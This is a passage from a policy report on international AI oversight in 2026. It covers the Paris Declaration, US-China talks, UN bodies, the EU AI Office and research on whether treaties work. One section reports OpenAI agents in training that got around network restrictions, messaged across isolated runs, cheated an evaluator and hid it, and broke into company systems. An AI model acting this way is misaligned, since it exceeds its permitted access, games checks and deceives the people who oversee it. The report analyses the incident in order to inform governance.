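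These gaps would matter in an incident like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report, how soon to call and whom to ask for. The Chinese officials who took the call would have had to judge whether they were hearing about an accident or a cover story for spying. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He argues that without shared criteria for an alert, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

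Trade and finance officials appear to run the dialogue. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue just before the summit, as part of their regular trade consultations. Bessent, who speaks for the American side, is a finance official. Trade officials are an odd choice for judging whether a model has escaped its developer's control, but their talks had already reached an eighth round, so the dialogue at least starts with people who meet regularly. However, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

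It is not clear whether the November round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to cover ways of testing models. But Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". That would be a shift for Trump. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

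After the meeting, Bessent described one concrete result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He spoke of "major" military operations but did not define "major". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session of the dialogue. The agreement could prevent a disaster, but it concerns how armed forces use AI and does not cover its development by companies.

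The channel is the only arrangement of the autumn under which the United States and China both expect to give each other specific information about frontier models. But each government would decide whether its own incident was serious, and the other would have no way to check. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow also cited by EconoTimes, suggests that the two could begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. If that went well, officials would at least know one another before a real emergency.

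### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, leaders of nine states and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Governments and companies make many of the declaration's commitments together, whereas in Seoul the companies made theirs in a separate document.

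This text has stronger verbs than the others. Its signatories "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation" with three parts.

Policymakers, researchers and developers are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. These risks include misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. Without a common framework, one laboratory might test a model's hacking skills on school exercises and another on live company networks, and nobody could compare the two results. The signatories did not decide who would write the framework or by when. They recognised a role for the International Network, which could make methods and results easier to compare, but did not assign it any tasks.

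The signatories also agreed to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" hold testing tools, risk assessments and results of stress tests. Researchers anywhere could then look up how a model did on a given test and run the same test on another model. However, each signatory decides which of its findings are sensitive, and companies have the most reason to withhold the most dangerous results. The repository does not yet have a host, budget or opening date.

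In the most strongly worded promise, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. The promise applies "across the model lifecycle", so it covers development as well as deployment. But the standards are those that the national authorities establish or recognise, so a company in a country without such standards can comply without doing anything. The wording also doesn't specify which country's authorities oversee a company that works in many. The obvious answer for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft is the United States, which did not sign.

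Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". These qualifications could let a company that allows little outside testing today continue without change.

The commitment on shutting models down is firmer. Developers will build mechanisms to stop the operation of models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Few promises to governments have so explicitly covered what companies do internally. But developers have not committed to using these mechanisms at any particular point. The Paris Declaration mentions the companies' Seoul commitments as groundwork, but it has no equivalent of their promise to stop at risk thresholds set in advance.

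The verbs are softer where the signatories could not agree on a duty. Developers "acknowledge" the risk from people who strip the safeguards out of models with published weights, a practice known as abliteration, and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they do not promise to act on it. They also "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management. Because the main verb is "recognize", this clause states an opinion, despite the word "must".

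In the part on reporting, the signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detail that follows is weaker. They recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. They do not require companies to report incidents within a set time or to a particular body.

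The idea of a new body appears here in about the mildest form possible. The Paris signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". This is weaker than the request in the Call for Control, where leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution. The signatories could keep their promise and still conclude that a mechanism would not help.

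Five of the states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the Call, so they probably did not lose interest in an institution within seven weeks. More likely, France, Japan, the United Kingdom or some of the companies would not support one. If so, the softer wording was needed for a text that included several frontier developers. The signatories did cite the Call with approval, as part of the groundwork for cooperation.

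The governments' clearest promise is to whistleblowers. Policymakers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Anyone could check this promise in a year by asking each of the nine governments where a whistleblower should write. The protection may not reach far, however, because an engineer in San Francisco who wrote to a British or Norwegian office would probably still depend on American law if the company then dismissed him.

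None of the commitments carries a consequence for breaking it. The closest is a passage in which policymakers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Such a law could give companies a strong financial reason to be careful. But it would apply only after damage occurred, so a company that skipped an evaluation and happened to cause no damage would pay nothing.

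### The Manchester Compact and the Dumfries House Principles

Three weeks after Paris, on 30 November, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact for the United Kingdom's 2027 G20 presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four guardrails: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and reporting of incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. The compact does not yet require anything of other governments, because Burnham is still asking them to support it.

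If governments adopted the Compact, two of the guardrails would bear directly on the six questions, since they concern reporting and outside checks. Under the proposal, Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, should set out standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Burnham told developers that the institute could help assess their models independently. The institute has the advantage of already existing, whereas nobody has designed the institution in the Call for Control. But it belongs to one government, and other G20 members might not want a British agency to judge their companies or know the results.

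The forum is a harder problem. The G20's ministers reached the Carolina Principles by consensus only three months earlier, after the United States had lobbied against new oversight bodies. A compact that needs every member's agreement could end up with similar wording, perhaps committing members only to "aim to" meet each guardrail. Burnham could instead gather only the willing governments, as the hosts in Paris did, but he would then lose the G20's main advantage, that both the United States and China are members.

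The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December differ in that they do not come from governments. King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, to a Scottish estate in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants, according to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). Under the principles, AI should, among other things, serve people and the environment, be safe, honest and transparent by design, and leave humans accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles also describe caution at the frontier as "common sense".

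The Dumfries House Principles on AI offer values and limits by which people can judge their choices. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), says the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and provides for no body, deadline, reports or checks. The companies' relationship to the text is a little uncertain. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories but adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind them, while Ditchley describes them only as participants who contributed.

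The principles brought in Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon, none of which signed in Paris. That could help if someone later turns the principles into duties. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice. For him, this means making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring systems as they change, and being ready to step in when something goes wrong.

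Some of the same companies have accepted firmer terms at home. LaCasse reports that the White House's AI task force and major developers have agreed on deadlines for commitments that the developers made in September. Companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships for third-party evaluation by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown. Still, the deadlines are evidence that developers will accept more than vague principles. The international texts lack dates at least partly because nobody with influence over the companies insisted on including them.

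### Which elements the texts supply

Together, the autumn's texts contain much of an oversight mechanism: the institution in the Call for Control, the incident alerts in the US-China channel, the evaluation framework and repository from Paris, and the independent checks in the proposed Compact. But no group of states has agreed to all of them. The United States and China joined only in the Carolina Principles and their own channel, and neither provides for anyone outside a company or its government to examine a model. The states that want outside evaluation have promised it mainly to one another.

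The table shows what each text provides. "Requested" means that the signatories asked others for something, and "proposed" that one government has suggested it.

| | Carolina Principles, 2 September | Call for Control, 21 September | US-China dialogue and channel, 25 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November | Manchester Compact, 30 November | Dumfries House Principles, 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
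| **Parties** | G20 members, including the US and China | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | US and China | 9 states and 9 companies | UK, as proposer | Companies and individuals took part; no states |
| **Body** | None | Requested: UN members to "explore creating" one | A recurring dialogue and an alert channel; staffing not public | None; value in "exploring whether" a mechanism would help | None; UK institute to draft standards | None |
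| **Defined task** | Promote innovation | For the possible institution: standards, verification, convening states | Exchange views; warn of serious incidents | Common evaluation framework and shared repository | Proposed: four guardrails | Values to guide choices |
| **Dated plan** | None | None | Next round due in November 2026; unclear whether it met | None | Draft standards before the Miami summit in December | None |
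| **Duty to report** | None | Requested: shared reports of serious incidents | Alerts expected; no public trigger | Commitment to publish non-sensitive findings and disclose known risks; no deadline | Proposed | None |
| **Outside check** | None | Requested: independent evaluation before deployment | None | Commitment to third-party evaluation under national authorities; qualified for developers | Proposed | None |
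| **Consequence of a breach** | None | None | None | None | None announced | None |

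## Which international bodies exist, and what may they do?

Several international bodies now review research on advanced AI, bring governments together, compare ways of testing models and publish what companies report about themselves. None of the global bodies can make a developer hand over a model or stop training it, except one whose power to do so is mainly theoretical. The EU's AI Office, a regional body, has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026.

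### Bodies that gather evidence

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 so that all governments could draw on the same account of the technology. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), defines the Panel's work as "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. It does not test models, and it cannot cover military AI. Its reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that a certain safeguard often fails, but not that they should ban the models that depend on it.

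The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must disclose conflicts of interest, which matters because some come from the private sector, as the United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Governments had adopted the resolution by consensus, but less than six months later the United States and Paraguay voted against the list of members, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' meeting record.

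The Assembly gave the Panel no new money. It asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute, as long as the contributions are public. A company could therefore help fund a panel that writes about its products. When a journalist asked Guterres how a system that was running out of money could pay for the Panel, he said he was sure there would be many ways to find the funds, according to the UN transcript.

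Governments also left the Panel's working rules vague. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the American think tank CFR, compares it with the UN's panels on climate and biodiversity, where a plenary of all member states decides on procedures, including conflict-of-interest rules. For the AI Panel, governments could not agree on detailed principles and did not settle who would write the rules. They also did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates it, though, with members from two other UN agencies, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

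One advantage of the loose design is that the Panel's findings need no approval from the UN, so a government cannot hold up a sentence it dislikes. But Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that the Panel has not established its independence from industry or states, since governments appoint its members and its reports follow a political calendar. Both points seem right, and readers have little information for judging how the Panel reached its conclusions.

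The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' term began. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also notes that governments need evidence to regulate well but may miss their chance if they wait for conclusive proof. According to United Nations in India's *AI explained*, the Panel found that more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines already exist but people rarely test whether they work, and that many safety assessments come from the companies that develop the technology.

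### What the Panel could see of an incident

The Panel's first brief, in September 2026, shows how an evidence body handles an incident inside a company. It concerns AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations took a series of actions that no human directed step by step. They got around network restrictions, exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

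The Panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle comparable risks, but it made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is a reason for governments to pool their reports.

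*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, relies for its facts on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research, according to its web page. The Panel's founding resolution gives it no right to request OpenAI's logs or question its engineers, so it would have had very little to analyse if the companies had disclosed nothing.

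Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel misread the case. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that a harmful shortcut was the logical route for agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They would rather governments made companies legally liable for such damage than treated it as a technical mystery about the model.

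This criticism is partly fair. The Panel discussed liability, but mostly to list the difficulties, such as proving what caused a loss. However, it named neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, which is close to the critics' own view. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless with an agent that has learned to cheat. An inspector with access to the training records could help determine how much each contributed, whereas a panel that reviews published material largely has to accept the companies' and METR's accounts.

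### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and has a narrower scope. It began as a British initiative at Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it too. Independent experts, supported by a secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute, write the report, which reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. The first full edition was published in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the UN Panel, the experts do not recommend policies and have no power to demand information from developers.

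Governments advise on the *International AI Safety Report* through a panel. According to the membership notice, the EU, the OECD, the UN and the 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley can each nominate someone to advise the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, on the content. China has a seat on the panel. The advisers are also supposed to promote the findings at home.

The Safety Report and the UN Panel now do similar work under the same scientist, but each offers governments something different. The UN Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly and members from every region, and it also covers AI's benefits. The Safety Report can go deeper into the technical risks. Neither has a mandate to get anyone to act on a warning. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session on the Safety Report in New Delhi on 20 February 2026,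 where Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk because they can run for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. OpenAI's agents began to do much the same about three months later.

### Places to talk

The UN resolution that created the Panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society meet for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share good practices. The Panel presents its annual report there. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

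The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026, in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. No other forum on AI brings together so many governments. The United States took part, but only at working level.

The outcome of the Global Dialogue was a co-chairs' summary. Governments did not negotiate it, so it does not commit them to anything. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the gaps in computing power and skills between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of these specifically concerns the oversight of frontier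 developers.

One reason may be that governments most wanted capacity-building, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and institutions. In the written consultations before the meeting, they were the only group to rank it first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The pressing problem for most of the states at the meeting is that they have too little AI, so a forum that represents them well will probably spend much of its time on that problem.

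The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. It will be more demanding because the resolution requires the co-chairs to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. Governments will then use these understandings when they review the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

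At that review they may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution provides for annual meetings but sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants understood that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. UN Secretary-General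 António Guterres attended the ceremony, but the organisation is not part of the UN system.

The states have signed a founding agreement and the ministry calls them founding members, but it has not announced that the agreement is in force. Whether the organisation exists yet depends on whether one counts from signing or from entry into force. The ministry has also not mentioned a budget, a power to inspect developers or a duty on members to report. For now, the organisation seems to be a forum for cooperation and technical help.

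Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the World AI Cooperation Organization more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and said that no Western country and few African ones had joined. The remark about Africa looks too harsh, since The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the founders, about a third of the total.

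The organisation could still matter for oversight, because China is the only country besides the United States with several frontier developers. Beijing has not said that it wants to open Alibaba or DeepSeek to international review, but if it decided to, it might prefer a body in Shanghai.

### Joint testing

The International Network is the only global arrangement whose members test models themselves. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. Each member pays for its own institute or office, and the Network has no inspectors of its own. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

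The members have run joint exercises since the Network's launch in November 2024. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later, a larger group tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages. In an exercise reported in July 2025, members tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive data, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

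These exercises mainly examined testing methods. Suppose that testers in Nairobi and Tokyo give a model the same dangerous request, one in Swahili and the other in Japanese, and it refuses only the Japanese version. The safeguard may be weaker in Swahili, the translation may have changed the request, or the two teams may disagree on what counts as a refusal. An international inspectorate would need answers to such questions before anyone trusted its results, so the work is useful even though it does not monitor any company.

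In the first two exercises, the testers used models with published weights, so they needed no permission. Companies provide access to unreleased models through agreements with individual governments. Tanner and colleagues report that the American testing centre, CAISI, made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. A June 2026 executive order also set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access before a release.

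An American institute's access to a model does not extend to other institutes in the Network, such as those in Canada or Kenya, and the American institute would need to be free to share what it found. A developer can also decline a voluntary agreement. The Network could become the technical staff of a future oversight body, as the Paris signatories seem to hope, but it cannot require anyone to submit a model.

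### Reporting by companies and by states

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The code, which the G7 agreed on in October 2023, lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as assessing risks before and after release and protecting model weights. Under the framework, a company answers a standard questionnaire about how it does these things, and the OECD publishes the answers. It published the first reports in April 2025, from 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

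The questionnaire at least lets readers compare companies on the same points, and seeing a vague answer next to a detailed one is informative. But companies take part voluntarily and decide how much to disclose, and the OECD does not audit their answers. If a company says that outsiders test all its major models, readers must either trust the claim or check with the testers.

The OECD updated the framework in May 2026. The new version draws on additional data sources, and efforts are under way to get more people to use the OECD's system for classifying AI incidents, according to the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. Wider use of the system could make reports from different countries easier to combine. A month later, the G7's leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts, so political support for it may be fading.

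The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights would give its parties a binding duty to report, but it is not in force. It would also require them to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only the EU had ratified the convention.

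According to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three members. Three months must then pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

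A conference of the parties would then meet. Each party would report to it on what it had done to carry out the treaty, first within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference could discuss problems and make recommendations, but it could not inspect a company or fine a state. Each state would also need an independent authority at home to oversee compliance.

The convention is binding, but its exemptions and the choices it leaves to states would limit its effect on frontier AI. It exempts national defence and, in most cases, research and development on systems not yet available for use. States may either apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has declared it will. The EU will rely on its own AI Act for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in Europe. These declarations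 contain little about companies that are still training their models.

### What the EU AI Office can do now

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which pays for it from the EU budget. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, a law that applies in all 27 member states. Companies based outside the EU have to comply if they offer their models there, so the Office has powers over OpenAI and DeepSeek as well as Mistral.

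The Act imposes further duties on developers when the computation used to train a model reaches an agreed amount, called a compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

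These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can do the following:

- require a developer to hand over documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the company's interface or other technical means, including to the source code
- require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious systemic risk
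- restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far more than any global body can threaten. Refusing access for an evaluation can itself lead to a fine. General-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, but those are separate from the rules on general-purpose models.

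The Office's powers are also limited. The Commission can evaluate a model only to judge compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent experts. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and will often not cover a company's purely internal use of its own model. Developers have to think about the rules during training if they plan to sell the model in Europe, but may not have to if they never intend to sell it there.

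### The bodies by function

The table sorts the bodies by their main function. Several do a little of something else as well.

| Function | Body | Members | Access to models | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | None of its own; uses research and disclosures | Prescribe policy, cover military AI or demand data |
| **Evidence** | International AI Safety Report | Independent experts, with government advisers | None of its own | Demand data |
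| **Talk** | UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | Bind governments or companies |
| **Talk** | World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | None announced | No announced powers over developers |
| **Testing** | International Network | 10 founding members | Published weights; members' own agreements | Require a developer to submit a model |
| **Reporting** | OECD Hiroshima framework | Companies that volunteer | None; uses companies' answers | Require reports |
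| **Reporting, once in force** | Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | None; states report | Inspect or fine |
| **Enforcement** | EU AI Office | 27 EU states | Can require access | Halt development generally |

### Can any global body require access or order a halt?

None of the global bodies in the table can order a government to stop a training run on its territory or let experts examine a model, but the UN Security Council in principle has the legal power to do so. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can determine that a situation threatens international peace and then give orders that bind every UN member. It used this power to order Iran to suspend nuclear work and, after the Gulf War of 1991, to require Iraq to admit weapons inspectors. An order about AI would bind the state, which would then have to make the company obey.

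The United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, can each veto a UN Security Council order on AI. *Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI and has barely worked out when AI would count as a threat to peace. A dedicated body under the Council would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists.

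The Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, at France's initiative. France argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Given its objection to the discussion, the United States is very unlikely to vote for an order against an American company.

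At least one global body therefore has the legal power to require access or order a halt, but none could do either in practice today. The AI Office can, but it is a regional body, and its powers mostly cover models that companies offer in Europe. If an American company trained a model in Texas and used it only to write its own code, the Office would often have no legal power over it. Only the American authorities could step in, or the Security Council if the United States did not use its veto.

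## Do international agreements work without monitoring or enforcement?

Hardly any of the AI texts described so far let an outsider check whether a party has complied, and almost none penalise a breach. Older agreements on weapons, trade, pollution and crime often have the same gaps, and researchers have studied their results. Agreements without monitoring or enforcement tend to hold when the parties promised roughly what they would have done anyway, or when the victims of a breach can see it and retaliate. They tend to fail when a party can gain by cheating and easily hide it. Whether an agreement is legally binding matters less than one might expect. For example, the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme in breach of a binding treaty, and a task force with no treaty behind it got dozens of governments to rewrite their banking laws.

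### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman of York University and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

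Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable effect. A few treaties were associated with harm. For example, studies found worse human rights practices and more child labour in states after they joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

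The team also compared four design features in the treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with success. A treaty had enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

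Treaties negotiated in small groups did better than those negotiated in large ones, perhaps because a text that needs everyone's consent gets weaker as more countries join the talks. Effects were also larger when researchers counted from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that negotiations themselves change behaviour, through the contacts and public attention they bring.

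### Why the results need caution

Countries choose which treaties to join, so these studies are prone to selection bias. A government that tortures nobody can sign a ban on torture without changing its behavior, so simply comparing countries that signed with those that didn't would overstate the treaty's effect. The comparison can also understate the effect if governments with bad records sign to improve their image.

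The finding on enforcement has the same problem. If governments accept penalties only in treaties they already expect to keep, those treaties will look effective even if the penalties do nothing.

Even in finance, where treaties did best, researchers have disagreed about whether they change what states do. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, a state promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that accepted this duty mostly complied. Jana von Stein objected that the states that signed were already the ones most likely to behave that way. Simmons and Hopkins replied in *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accepted that states do not take on such commitments at random, but still found an effect when they compared signatories with similar states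 that had not signed. This kind of matching helps, but only accounts for differences that researchers have measured.

The lack of a measurable effect is also weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Hoffman's team pooled results on subjects as different as tariffs and torture by converting each one into a z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from random noise. A z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, and human rights researchers have far less data than customs offices collect on trade. For example, nearly every country joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child within about five years, which left few non-members for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either failed or had too little rigorous study.

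The review is therefore a good reason to doubt that a treaty without penalties will do much on its own, but it is weaker evidence that adding penalties would make such a treaty effective.

Trade treaties can succeed without formal enforcement because countries can retaliate against violations. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, which compares several treaty systems, explains that trade agreements rest on an exchange of benefits. If one country raises its tariffs, its partner can do the same. Governments can't respond to human rights violations in this way, because none would torture its own citizens to punish another country for torture.

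Trade agreements also have built-in monitors. Dai, who studies how treaty systems get information, points out that some use inspectors while others leave monitoring to those harmed by a breach. An exporter charged an illegal tariff notices at the border and complains to its own government. A trade treaty without inspectors may therefore still have both monitoring and penalties, supplied by its members.

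### Do states mean to comply?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments mostly intend to keep their agreements. Both were lawyers who had held senior posts in the US government, and they gave a lot of weight to how officials work. Once a ministry has a rule, it follows the rule by default, and an official who wants to break it has to win over colleagues. States also negotiate terms they find acceptable, since nobody can bind them without their consent.

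Chayes and Chayes knew of no one who had supplied evidence for Louis Henkin's remark, often repeated by lawyers, that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time, and they admit that nobody can prove it. They thought the opposite view, that states keep promises only when it suits them, was equally untestable. They chose to assume that states act in good faith because this directs attention to things that negotiators can improve.

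In their account, most breaches have one of three causes:

- **Unclear wording.** World trade rules banned import quotas, so American lawyers in the Nixon years arranged for Japanese steel producers to limit their own exports "voluntarily". Whether this broke the rules was open to argument.
- **Lack of capacity.** A state that promises to cut sulphur emissions has to change what power stations and drivers do. It needs laws, inspectors, scientists and money, and even rich countries can fall short.
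- **Time.** Large social and economic changes take years, so a state may be out of line with a treaty while it is still moving in the right direction.

To address these causes, Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, practical help, regular reporting and a place to settle disputes. They have little faith in sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and rarely used. They also defend loose agreements, because a vague text "may be the beginning of increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem".

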